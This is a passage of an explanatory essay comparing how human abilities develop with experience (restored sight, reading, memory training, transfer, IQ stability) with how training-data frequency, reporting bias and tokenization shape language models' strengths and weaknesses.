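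Removing a cloudy lens sharpens the image at once, but some patients kept improving for months, so their brains had probably changed too. Practice at the test is an unlikely explanation because they did so few trials. Kalia and colleagues found no link between improvement and age at surgery, but a link could easily go undetected with only 11 patients, all of whom had surgery at 8 or older. A man who lost his sight at 3 and regained it at 43 showed no improvement in contrast sensitivity over two years. Even the Prakash patients who improved most still had worse vision than other people their age. The sharpness of vision can also improve late. Of 53 Indian children who had surgery after the age of 8, 48 saw more sharply afterwards.

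Other visual abilities recover at very different speeds. According to MIT's *After lifetime blindness newly sighted can immediately identify human locomotion*, Prakash patients recognize the way people walk as soon as they can see. *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* cites a study in which newly sighted children were fooled by certain visual illusions right after surgery, so those illusions can't depend on years of seeing. Telling faces from other patterns takes longer. In *Emergence of categorical face perception after extended early-onset blindness* (Gandhi, Swami and colleagues, 2017), five patients couldn't do this at first but improved markedly over the following months.

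Linking sight with touch takes a few days. In one Prakash experiment, five children handled a toy shape and then tried to pick it out by sight from a pair. Within two days of surgery, they matched shapes correctly 98% of the time by touch alone and 92% by sight alone, but only 58% from touch to sight, when guessing would give 50%. Three took the test again later, one after just five days, and all three had improved without training. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the link between touch and sight is learned, and quickly. However, the children may not yet have seen the shapes as solid objects, so part of the difficulty may have been in vision itself.

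*Learning to see after early and extended blindness*, a review of such studies, lists lasting deficits in contrast sensitivity, the perception of complex shapes and motion coherence (seeing that some of the dots in a moving crowd share a direction). The abilities to see colour, recognise flat shapes and tell faces from other objects are less affected. The damage does not simply increase with the complexity of the task. *Biological Action Identification Does Not Require Early Visual Input for Development* describes patients who identified human actions very accurately but did badly at motion coherence, even after the researchers allowed for their blurred vision.

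Whether a task depends on fine spatial detail or on timing may better predict how well people who gained sight late can do it. Gupta, Vogelsang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Early Visual Experience in Cross‐Signal Dependency Detection*, note that these patients have lasting trouble with sharpness, shapes and identifying faces, but do better with tasks that unfold over time. In their test, participants watched two flashing discs for 20 seconds and then had to choose which one flashed more nearly in step with a ring or a series of beeps. Fifteen people who had gained their sight at least three years earlier chose correctly 77.7% of the time, compared with 86.6% for people with normal sight who saw blurred images.

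Another 12 children showed no clear improvement in the first month after surgery, so the ability may take years to develop. But these children were almost eight years younger on average than the long-term group, so age could explain some of the difference. Motion coherence also doesn't fit the distinction well, since it involves movement and still recovers poorly.

Years of seeing can make up for much of the effect of early blindness. In *Vision Following Extended Congenital Blindness*, Ostrovsky, Andalman and Sinha (2006) tested a woman who had been blind until she was 12. Twenty years after surgery, her vision was still not sharp, but she was proficient at more complex visual tasks.

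### How reading reuses older circuits

Reading is too recent a skill for people to have evolved brain circuits specifically for it. In *Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps*, Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen (2007) proposed that people learn to read through neuronal recycling, in which a new cultural skill takes over circuits that evolved for something similar and are still flexible enough to change. They argued that the circuits' original function affects how easily people learn the new skill.

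In skilled readers of scripts as different as English and Chinese, written words activate nearly the same small region on the underside of the left half of the brain. Neuroscientists call it the visual word form area, and it lies among regions that respond to faces and objects. If reading reuses a region that evolved to recognize objects, that would also explain why children often confuse b with d. A cup is the same cup whichever way its handle points, so it helps to treat an object and its mirror image as the same thing, but readers have to stop doing this with letters. *Literacy Breaks Mirror Invariance for Visual Stimuli* (Pegado et al., 2014) found that adults who could read had trouble treating mirror images as matching, even with pictures, while adults who couldn't read had no trouble.

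In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues looked for the corresponding changes in the brain. They scanned 63 adults, of whom 10 couldn't read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. The better people read, the more strongly text activated the visual word form area. This area responded slightly less to faces in good readers, which suggested that words and faces compete for it. Learning to read also strengthened activity in other visual areas and in a region that handles the sounds of speech.

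Adults who never learned to read usually differ from readers in other ways, such as income and years at school. The people who learned to read as adults are therefore an important comparison, because many of them had also missed school as children. They showed most of the same changes, which also means that reading has no strict sensitive period like the one for vision in a kitten with one eye closed.

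Later studies suggest that reading takes less away from other abilities than "recycling" implies. For *The Emergence of the Visual Word Form*, Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues (2018) scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year at school. Patches of the brain that had responded weakly to tools began responding to words, and they continued to respond to tools. For *Learning to Read Recycles Visual Cortical Networks Without Destruction*, Alexis Hervais-Adelman and colleagues (2019) studied adults in India who ranged from illiterate to highly literate. They found no sign that reading had reduced the brain's response to faces or other pictures. A new skill can evidently share a circuit with an old one, at least when the old skill uses that circuit only weakly.

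### Why skills arrive in an order

Children talk before they read and count before they do algebra. Often the simpler skill is part of the harder one. A child who reads by sounding out words has to know which sounds the letters stand for and which spoken word they form. Practice also matters, because someone who still struggles to decode each word has little attention left for what the sentence means. Some skills also let children learn new things. For example, a baby who learns to crawl can explore objects that were previously out of reach.

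If children learn one skill before another, the order alone doesn't prove that the first supports the second, since both may depend on the child's age. For example, some babies learn to walk without ever crawling. Better evidence comes from longitudinal studies, in which researchers test the same children more than once to see which early skills predict later ones.

In *Early Predictors of High School Mathematics Achievement* (2012), Robert Siegler and colleagues analyzed two national surveys that tested 3,677 British and 599 American children in primary school and again five or six years later. Children who knew more about fractions and division in primary school tended to do better later in algebra and in mathematics as a whole. This held even among children with similar family backgrounds and similar scores in other arithmetic, general intelligence and working memory (the ability to hold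 information in mind while using it). The link to algebra makes sense, because solving an equation such as ¾x = 6 means dividing by a fraction.

Still, these surveys did not randomly assign some children to learn fractions better than others, so other differences between the children could explain part of the link between fractions and algebra. In *State and Trait Effects on Individual Differences in Children's Mathematical Development* (2014), Drew Bailey and colleagues separated the effect of what a child already knew from the effect of lasting differences between children, such as general ability or support at home, and found that the lasting differences mattered much more. A child who is good at fractions at ten may therefore do well in algebra mostly because of these lasting differences, and extra lessons in fractions could help less than the correlation suggests.

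### Seventy-nine digits and six letters

Although some skills build on each other, practice may not strengthen the mind in general. William Chase and Anders Ericsson, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, studied one student, known as SF, to test how far the benefits of practice extend. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) reported the results in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*.

SF had an average memory and average intelligence for a student. A researcher read random digits to him at a rate of one per second, and he tried to repeat them in order. If he got them all right, the next list was one digit longer, and if he made a mistake it was one digit shorter. He practised for about an hour a day, three to five days a week, for more than a year and a half. The number of digits he could repeat rose from seven at the start to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice.

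After half of the lists, chosen at random, SF described what he had been thinking. He was a keen long-distance runner and had begun to turn groups of three or four digits into running times. He remembered 3492, for instance, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When digits didn't make a plausible time, he often turned them into an age, so 893 became 89.3, a very old man. Later he arranged these groups into larger ones, which let him retrieve them in order.

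The researchers then tested whether this method explained his performance. His span fell almost to its starting level on lists he couldn't turn into running times, and rose by 22% on lists made up entirely of possible running times.

After three months of practice, the researchers tested SF for one session with letters instead of digits. He could repeat about six consonants, roughly what an untrained student manages. He also still grouped digits in threes and fours, so his short-term memory had apparently not grown. He had learned to store digits in long-term memory very quickly, using knowledge that didn't help with letters.

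The letter test was a single session with one person, well before he reached 79 digits. But a second runner, DD, learned SF's method and got past 60 digits, so SF's success didn't depend on a rare gift. Many intelligence tests include digit span because it usually reflects a person's general memory. After SF's training, his score was a very poor guide to his general memory.

### When training carries over

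Transfer is improvement on one task caused by learning or training on another. Psychologists call it near transfer when the tasks are similar and far transfer when they are not. SF's training produced no detectable transfer even to letters, but he trained on only one task and used a very specific method. Commercial "brain training" usually includes several tasks, and its sellers have often claimed that it improves reasoning or school results.

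*Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence or Other Measures of "Far Transfer"* (2016) is a meta-analysis by Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme that combined the results of 145 comparisons from 87 publications. People who trained their working memory did better on other working memory tests immediately afterwards, but they showed no convincing gains in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic compared with people who had spent the time on a different activity.

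The choice of comparison group explains much of the disagreement about working memory training. Jacky Au and colleagues (2015), in *Improving Fluid Intelligence with Training on Working Memory*, summarized 20 studies of a task in which people watch for items that match one shown a few steps earlier. They found a gain in reasoning of 0.24 standard deviations, or three to four IQ points. Melby-Lervåg and Hulme replied that such gains came largely from studies whose comparison groups did nothing. People who know they are in training may try harder on the final test, and a group that does nothing can't control for that.

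In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), Giovanni Sala and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses, including some on chess, music and video games. After they adjusted for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average far transfer was zero.

In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob analysed data on more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of schooling raised intelligence test scores by about one to five IQ points. Because able children tend to stay in school longer, the researchers concentrated on studies that could separate this tendency from the effect of schooling, such as studies of countries that had raised the school leaving age.

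This doesn't necessarily contradict the findings on brain training. A year at school lasts far longer than a few weeks of memory exercises and covers vocabulary, arithmetic and many other things that intelligence tests draw on. Many cases of near transfer could together raise the total score without any far transfer.

### How stable test scores are over a lifetime

Scotland has unusually good evidence on how well a child's rank at 11 predicts their rank in old age, which might be poorly if schooling can raise scores. On 1 June 1932, almost every schoolchild in the country born in 1921 took the same intelligence test, and children born in 1936 took it in 1947. Decades later, Ian Deary and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh traced some of them in and around the city and tested them again. These two groups, with 550 and 1,091 members, are the Lothian Birth Cohorts.

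Deary, Whiteman and colleagues (2004), in *The Impact of Childhood Intelligence on Later Life*, found a correlation of 0.66 between the older group's scores at 11 and their scores on the same test at about 79. A correlation of 1 would mean that one score predicted the other perfectly, and 0 that it was no help at all. If $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which somebody scores above average, the best simple prediction is

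$$z_{79} = 0.66 \times z_{11}$$

On this estimate, a child with an IQ of 115, one standard deviation above average, would have an IQ of about 110 at age 79, measured against other people of that age. The square of the correlation is 0.44, so childhood scores account for 44% of the variance in scores 68 years later. That is a strong link over so long a time, but people's rankings can still change a lot.

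*The Stability of Intelligence from Age 11 to Age 90 Years* (Deary, Pattie and Starr, 2013) reports that the correlation with test scores at age 11 had fallen to 0.54 by age 90. Part of the fall occurred because people who live to 90 and volunteer for research tend to have scored well as children. Their scores therefore vary less than those of the whole population, which lowers the correlation. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 0.67.

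These figures describe how people rank against each other, not how high they score. On average, the group answered more questions correctly at 79 than at 11, but this doesn't affect the correlation if everyone gains by a similar amount. Schooling can therefore raise a whole population's scores while people's ranks stay mostly the same.

Education did change some people's places in the younger cohort. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated with Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?*, compared people who had the same score at 11 but different amounts of education. Those with more education did better on some of the ten tests taken at 70. The pattern fitted direct gains in particular skills better than a rise in general ability, the common factor that psychologists infer from correlations between test scores. This is consistent with the idea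 that school helps mostly through many cases of near transfer.

The 1932 test gives each person a single total, so it can't show whether their strengths and weaknesses stayed the same. Different abilities age at different rates. People usually get slower at handling simple information from early adulthood, while their vocabulary often keeps growing into middle age or later. A person's abilities may therefore be much more uneven at 70 than at 20. A standard profile shows little of this change because it compares each person with others of the same age, most of whom have also slowed down.

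## How the make-up of training text sets a model's strengths

During pretraining, a language model's weights change in response to a single number, which depends on how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, calculate this number, the next-token loss, in a way that amounts to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log p_\theta(w_j \mid c_j)$$

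The training text contains $M$ tokens. $w_j$ is one of them, $c_j$ is the preceding text that the model sees, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives the token with its current weights, $\theta$. A token the model predicted with certainty adds nothing to the total, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. A token it gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one it gave 0.01 adds 4.61.

The loss is an average over all tokens, and it gives a token in a medicine dose the same weight as a comma. A pattern therefore affects the loss in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose that learning a pattern raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.9, which lowers the loss on that token by 2.2. The average loss falls by 0.022 if the pattern matters for one token in a hundred, but by only 0.0000022 if it matters for one in a million.

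A pattern that is rare in the training text has little effect on a model's weights, however much users need the model to know it. Natural selection, by contrast, depends on how serious the consequences of a failure are, so it can favour an ability that a bird rarely uses, such as escaping from a hawk.

Common patterns stop dominating training once a model predicts them well, because they have almost no loss left to remove. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured the loss on individual tokens in Pythia, a family of openly available models. Losses close to zero were by far the most common but added little to the average. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits, meaning the model had given them a probability between one in 32 and about one in 1,000.

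Predicting some tokens takes much more than word counts. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) point out that simple statistics are enough to learn that "morning" often follows "Good". Michaud and colleagues give "2534 + 7261 = " as a harder case. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so learning to add is far more efficient than memorizing the sums.

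### Skills in order of frequency

Michaud and colleagues propose that predicting text breaks down into a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. In their quantization model, a language model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently needed skills first. How often text needs each skill follows a power law:

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

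Here $p_k$ is the share of training examples that require skill number $k$, counting from the most common. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly skills get rarer down the list. It is unrelated to the $\alpha$ that measured how deadly a failure is for an animal. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the 100th skill is needed 1,000 times less often than the first.

The model also assumes that learning any skill takes a fixed number of examples, $\tau$. A training set of $D$ examples contains about $Dp_k$ that need skill $k$. The last skill learned, number $n$, is therefore the one for which $Dp_n = \tau$, and solving for $n$ gives

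$$n \propto \left(\frac{D}{\tau}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, ten times as much data gives $10^{1/1.5}$, or about 4.6, times as many skills. Because the shares add up to 1, 38% of examples need the most common skill. If each skill takes 1,000 examples to learn, a model trained on a million examples would learn the first 52 skills, and one trained on ten million would learn the first 244. Reaching the 1,000th skill would take about 83 million examples.

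The value 0.5 is only for illustration. Michaud and colleagues measured an $\alpha$ of about 0.083 in the Pythia models, which would mean 8.4 times as many skills for ten times the data. But each extra skill would help so rarely that the part of the loss that training can remove would fall by only about 16%.

If this account is right, a language model's strengths and weaknesses depend heavily on how often its training text requires each ability, not on how difficult people find it. A model will therefore be better at an advanced skill that many texts require than at a task that any child can do but few texts require.

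### Are the skills really separate?

Michaud and colleagues first tried the idea on an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks. In each task, a network received a string of 100 ones and zeros and had to tell whether three particular positions held an odd or an even number of ones. Task frequencies followed a power law, so some tasks came up far more often than others. The networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency, making no progress on each one for a while and then mastering it quickly. The average loss over all 500 tasks fell smoothly because these jumps happened at different times. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the required structure into the dataset.

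On real text, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly between one size of Pythia model and the next, but on more of them it improved over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions depend on many skills, much as height depends on many genes. They also concede that learning may be gradual, with no separate skills involved.

To look for individual skills in a language model, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model had predicted correctly and grouped those that would change the model's weights in similar ways during training. Many of the groups made sense, such as one in which the model had continued a numerical sequence. The theory predicted that group sizes, ranked from largest to smallest, would follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least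 0.2, so the result is consistent with the prediction but also with many other values.

According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model accurately predicts how the loss falls as networks get larger but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training. In the quantization model, the time needed to reach skill $n$ grows as $n^{\alpha+1}$. In the paper's alternative, the Domino model, it grows only in proportion to $n$ for training methods that adapt the size of their updates. With these methods and $\alpha$ at 0.5, reaching the 100th skill would take 100 times as long as reaching the first, compared with 1,000 times in the quantization model.

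Another weakness of the quantization model is that it treats skills as independent, although many build on others. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 91 small tasks at intervals during pretraining. Some tasks combined two others, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires forming the "-ing" word and putting it in capitals. The models mostly learned the combined tasks after their parts. They learned copying first, then other simple operations on words, and multistep arithmetic late.

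The models also learned the tasks in similar orders, with correlations between models averaging 0.81 and never falling below 0.64. The nine models included one trained largely on computer code and another trained mostly on ordinary language. If frequency alone set the order, such different training data should have produced less similar orders, unless the simplest skills are needed most often in both kinds of text. However, the similarity appeared only when Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached a fixed level of accuracy. It disappeared when they used a fraction of each model's own best score instead, so the shared order may partly reflect which tasks are easier to score well on.

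*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which broad training gives a model what it needs for a narrow skill that builds on other skills. A model could therefore become good at a task that almost never appears in its training text, provided the text gives it enough practice in the skills the task depends on.

In the original model, network size and amount of data are also separate limits. Xu and colleagues trained fairly small models, with 72 million to 1.4 billion weights, on repeated passes through the same limited text. A shortage of text held back the large models more than the small ones. They therefore proposed a formula, based on the same idea of learning skills, in which the effects of size and data depend on each other. It fitted their results better than the plain quantization formula and the Chinchilla law, a standard formula that adds separate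 terms for size and data.

Other theories predict the same smooth curves without assuming separate skills, so a good fit doesn't establish that skills are separate. Michaud and colleagues cite one such theory, by Sharma and Kaplan, which derives a power law from the number of dimensions along which the data varies. There is better evidence that frequency matters than that skills come in indivisible units, and the first claim doesn't depend on the second.

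### Likely and unlikely answers

Frequency can also affect how well a model uses a skill that it has only partly learned. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues predicted that models trained to predict text would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, and somewhat better when the question was. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found all three effects. Both models are now old, so the GPT-4 figures that follow are historical.

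| What varied | Task | Common or likely | Rare or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Translating into two versions of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| The answer | Decoding a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
| The answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| The question | Encoding a sentence in a cipher | 21% | 11% |

The cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and decoding moves it back. Each message therefore has exactly one right answer, whether or not that answer is a sensible sentence. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely series of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

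The type of cipher also mattered. A shift of 13 places appears over 100 times more often on the internet than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 gave a fluent but wrong answer, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. A person who can do the first calculation can nearly always do the second.

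Bayes' rule, which combines evidence with how likely each possibility was to begin with, shows how frequency can cause such mistakes. Suppose a model has worked out many of the letters in a message, and they favour the right sentence over a wrong one by 20 to 1. Those odds hold if both sentences are equally common in text, but if the wrong one is 100 times more common, it leads by 5 to 1. A model that applied the cipher perfectly would rule out every wrong sentence, so frequency would make no difference.

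Training a model to reason more carefully should therefore weaken the effect. OpenAI's o1 was an early test, because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to work through problems in steps before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested the preview version on some of the same tasks. The model did much better than earlier ones, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

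In the first tests, the preview version of o1 did almost equally well on common and rare tasks. It scored 100% at making acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at making them from the second letters. Differences are hard to detect when scores are so close to 100%, so McCoy and colleagues made some of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also used far more reasoning tokens for the rarer second-letter acronyms than for the ordinary ones, even though it was almost equally accurate on both.

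These results are two years old and don't show how often a current model would make the same mistakes. Even a model with a perfect score on the original tasks could still have weaknesses, because o1's remaining ones showed up only in harder tasks and in the length of its reasoning. A model that can run code, however, can decode any such cipher with a few lines of Python. The 2024 study suggests adding components like a code interpreter, which don't depend on probability.

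### What writers leave out

How often something appears in text is also a poor measure of how common it is in the world. Writers seldom mention what their readers already know, so text overrepresents whatever is surprising, an effect called reporting bias. For example, a newspaper may mention the colour of a getaway car, but not that it had wheels.

The distortion can be large. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 sheep in a district are white and ten are black. Local writers mention the colour of every black sheep but of only ten white ones, so half of their mentions of colour are of black sheep. A model trained on this text would get the lowest loss by giving "black" and "white" equal probabilities wherever a writer mentions a sheep's colour, even though only 1% of the sheep are black.

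Models can learn obvious facts from text despite reporting bias, because writers also reveal them indirectly. A story in which somebody shears a flock to make undyed white jumpers implies that the sheep are white, even if it never mentions their colour. Writers of children's books and encyclopedias also state many obvious facts outright. Lupyan and colleagues cite research in which language models learned causal links and relationships between things people perceive, which many researchers had thought impossible to learn from text alone. How much a model misses therefore depends on how many indirect clues the text contains.

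Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that AI abilities are uneven because people's writing records the results of their thinking but little of the thinking itself. They use "cognitive dark matter" to mean brain functions that shape people's behaviour but are hard to infer from it. For example, someone may silently notice that a plan is failing, or have a sudden idea and write down only the finished solution. Their list also includes changing strategy, continuing to learn throughout life, coming up with new explanations, and understanding other people's minds and feelings.

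For example, Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models from late 2025 to write a web app for practising chess positions in which the player can checkmate in one move. The models could program a board with draggable pieces, but none could complete the task reliably, most often because the positions they chose were invalid. Even after repeated feedback, one system, Claude Code, kept using the same failing approach, although it had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions. The researchers expect that later models may fix this particular problem.

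If a model had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work, the task length at which it succeeded 80% of the time would be about 0.32 of the length at which it succeeded half the time. The ratio is about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4 and about 0.04 for people. People's success therefore falls much more slowly as tasks get longer, as it would if they noticed and corrected their own mistakes. But a group of people with mixed abilities could produce the same pattern without any self-correction, because the less able would fail early and the more able would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

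Mineault and colleagues think these weaknesses persist partly because AI companies rarely test for them. They collected the 37 benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported when releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and had GPT-5.2 sort them into three tiers by the most advanced mental function each one tested. The top tier contains functions such as flexibility, empathy and social reasoning. Nearly all the benchmarks fell into the middle tier, which includes planning and logical reasoning. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, in which it must cooperate with customers who need support.

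The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, mainly because a shortage of benchmarks for a skill doesn't show that the skill is missing from the training text. The tiers come from an earlier paper that sorted mental functions by how far AI research had got with them. That paper labelled the top tier "rarely explored", so few benchmarks should be expected there. The survey also used a language model to do the sorting, although the researchers repeated it 50 times to check that the results were stable.

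Text may contain more of people's inner lives than the thesis implies. Novels and diaries are full of private thoughts, and students explain their reasoning in online forums. Lupyan and colleagues argue that people learn about other minds largely by being told what others think. They cite evidence that deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have trouble with tests of understanding other people's beliefs. If language teaches children this much about other minds, it could also teach a model a good deal.

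Mineault and colleagues present their thesis as a proposal and suggest how to start testing it. They want to record people's eye movements, brain activity and spoken descriptions of their reasoning during suitable tasks, and then train models on the recordings. About 500 hours of data would be enough for a first attempt. The most informative test would compare two otherwise identical models, one trained on these recordings and the other on an equal amount of data that shows only what the people did.

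The thesis would gain real support if the model trained on the recordings got better at catching its own mistakes in new tasks and the other model did not. If both improved equally, that would suggest that models had just needed more examples. If neither improved, the cause might be the network's design or how developers train it. The thesis would also be much weaker if models acquired these abilities through ordinary training before anyone collected such data.

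### What text carries over from its authors

Text also contains solutions that no writer could have worked out alone. Lupyan and colleagues describe vocabulary as a store of ideas that earlier generations discovered. Almost every child can learn a system of number words, though hardly anyone could invent one. Without such words, people have trouble keeping track of exact quantities, even if they live in a society that uses numbers. A model trained on text receives thousands of these ready-made ideas, which helps explain how predicting words can produce a wide range of abilities.

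The same process could pass on people's mistakes. Language models show many of the cognitive biases found in people, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards it. These biases could come from pretraining or from fine-tuning, the later training on instructions and conversations. Fine-tuning was a plausible source because earlier work had found that models showed stronger biases after it.

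Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They ran every combination three times because chance differences in training also affect the results. They measured 32 biases by comparing each model's answers to neutral questions with its answers to the same questions when they included something that might bias the model. In the anchoring test, for example, a model chose what share of a budget to spend, either with no hint or after being asked whether it would spend more than 74%.

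Pretraining clearly affected models' biases more than fine-tuning data did. Itzhak and colleagues measured how closely models resembled each other with a silhouette score, which reaches 1 when every model is far closer to its own group than to the other. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, grouping them by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, and grouping them at random gave 0.014. These scores are low because the groups overlapped a good deal. The same pattern appeared in versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, that other developers had fine-tuned.

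Fine-tuning still greatly affected how strongly a bias showed. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score matches the human tendency. T5's score went from −0.03 before its original fine-tuning to 0.50 afterwards, while OLMo's went from 0.04 to −0.32, the opposite of the human tendency. In most versions of each model, the bias kept the same direction even after fine-tuning on the other model's data. Pretraining thus seems to have set the direction of the bias, although the bias was barely visible before fine-tuning.

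The experiment doesn't prove that the models copied these biases from human writing. OLMo and T5 differ in network design as well as pretraining text, so either could explain why their biases differ. Pretraining the same network on different collections of text would separate the two effects, but Itzhak and colleagues considered it too expensive. They also used a cheaper training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights, and didn't test the heavy reinforcement learning that newer models go through. OLMo's reversed belief bias also suggests that a model isn't a simple copy of the people whose writing it learned from.

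Much of a language model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses comes from a record of what people have already done. No nonhuman animal acquires its abilities this way. A nutcracker remembers where its seeds are because it buried them itself and because its ancestors needed to find theirs. A model may give a human-like answer because it faces a problem similar to a person's, or because its training text contains many such answers, so a similarity between their answers is weak evidence that the same process produced both.

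## How tokenization hides parts of the input

Before a language model is trained, developers build a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens and replaces each token with a number. The model learns only from these numbers, which don't show which letters each token contains.

### Byte-pair encoding, step by step

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which Singh and Strouse (2024) describe in *Tokenization counts*. It starts with single characters, counts how often each pair of neighbours appears in a large sample of text, and joins the most common pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose.

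Suppose the sample consists of "raw" five times, "rest" four times, "saw" twice and "star" twice. The starting vocabulary is the six letters a, e, r, s, t and w, and a pair counts only if it falls within a word.

| Round | Commonest pairs | New token | How the words now split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a+w (7), s+t (6), r+a (5) | aw | r·aw, r·e·s·t, s·aw, s·t·a·r |
| 2 | s+t (6), r+aw (5) | st | r·aw, r·e·st, s·aw, st·a·r |
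| 3 | r+aw (5), r+e (4), e+st (4) | raw | raw, r·e·st, s·aw, st·a·r |

To split a new word, the tokenizer applies the same joins in the same order. "Straw" starts as s·t·r·a·w, becomes s·t·r·aw, then st·r·aw, and ends up as two tokens, st·raw.

Real vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A typical tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025), though others may split it differently. If those tokens were numbered 41, 873 and 2,950, the model would receive only those three numbers.

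Developers accept this because tokenization gives the model far fewer items to process. The tokenizer that Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used in *Byte Language Models* averages 4.56 bytes per token, and an English letter is one byte. A model that read the same text byte by byte would process more than four times as many items.

Tokenization hides letters but doesn't destroy the information about them. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens:

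$$\#_r(\text{strawberry}) = \#_r(\text{st}) + \#_r(\text{raw}) + \#_r(\text{berry}) = 0 + 1 + 2 = 3$$

A model could therefore count letters exactly if it had learned how many of each letter every token contains.

### Learning to spell without seeing letters

Reporting bias affects spelling too, since writers hardly ever mention which letters an ordinary word contains. Models still learn some spelling from indirect evidence, which Sato and Sasano (2026) investigated in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* They trained a small language model on web text, then trained a separate program to predict from the model's internal representation of a token whether the token contained a particular letter. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 66.7% of the time for their model and 84.0% for GPT-J, a larger public model. For their own model, it was more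 accurate on tokens of up to three letters (80.4%) than on tokens of seven or more (62.3%).

Sato and Sasano then retrained the model on altered text. In one version they gave every token its own random spelling, which kept the grammar but removed the resemblance between related words such as "dreams" and "dreaming". Accuracy fell to 53.8%, so this resemblance is an important clue. In another version they replaced every letter at random, which should have left nothing to learn, yet accuracy was 58.2%. Accuracy dropped to 50.0% only when they treated whole words as tokens.

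The remaining clue came from the tokenizer. In the example above, "r" and "aw" can never be neighbouring tokens within a word, because the tokenizer would have joined them into "raw". Missing pairs like this reveal a little about which letters tokens begin and end with.

The tokenizer also affects how long a model takes to learn spelling. Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, trained small models on 19 artificial tasks. Seven involved only whole words, such as reversing their order, and 12 involved letters, such as deleting every r. The words were random strings of four, six or eight letters, so the models couldn't rely on meaning. The models learned the word tasks easily, but on the letter tasks they made no progress for a long time and then improved suddenly. The improvement came later with larger vocabularies and longer tokens.

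Cosma and colleagues found that the delay before a model started to succeed grew roughly in proportion to the square root of its vocabulary size. Doubling the vocabulary should make the delay about 1.41 times as long. One of their models, with 45 million weights, started to succeed after 180,000 training steps with 8,192 words and after 260,000 with 16,384, which is 1.44 times as long. When they added a small component that supplied the letters in each token, the same model needed 53,000 steps with either vocabulary.

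Supplying the letters removed most of the delay, which is good evidence that hiding them caused it. The step counts don't carry over to commercial models, which are far larger and train on real text. But real text may be harder to learn from. When Cosma and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia and the tokenizers of two well-known models, the model without the extra component never learned the letter tasks.

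### Regrouping the digits

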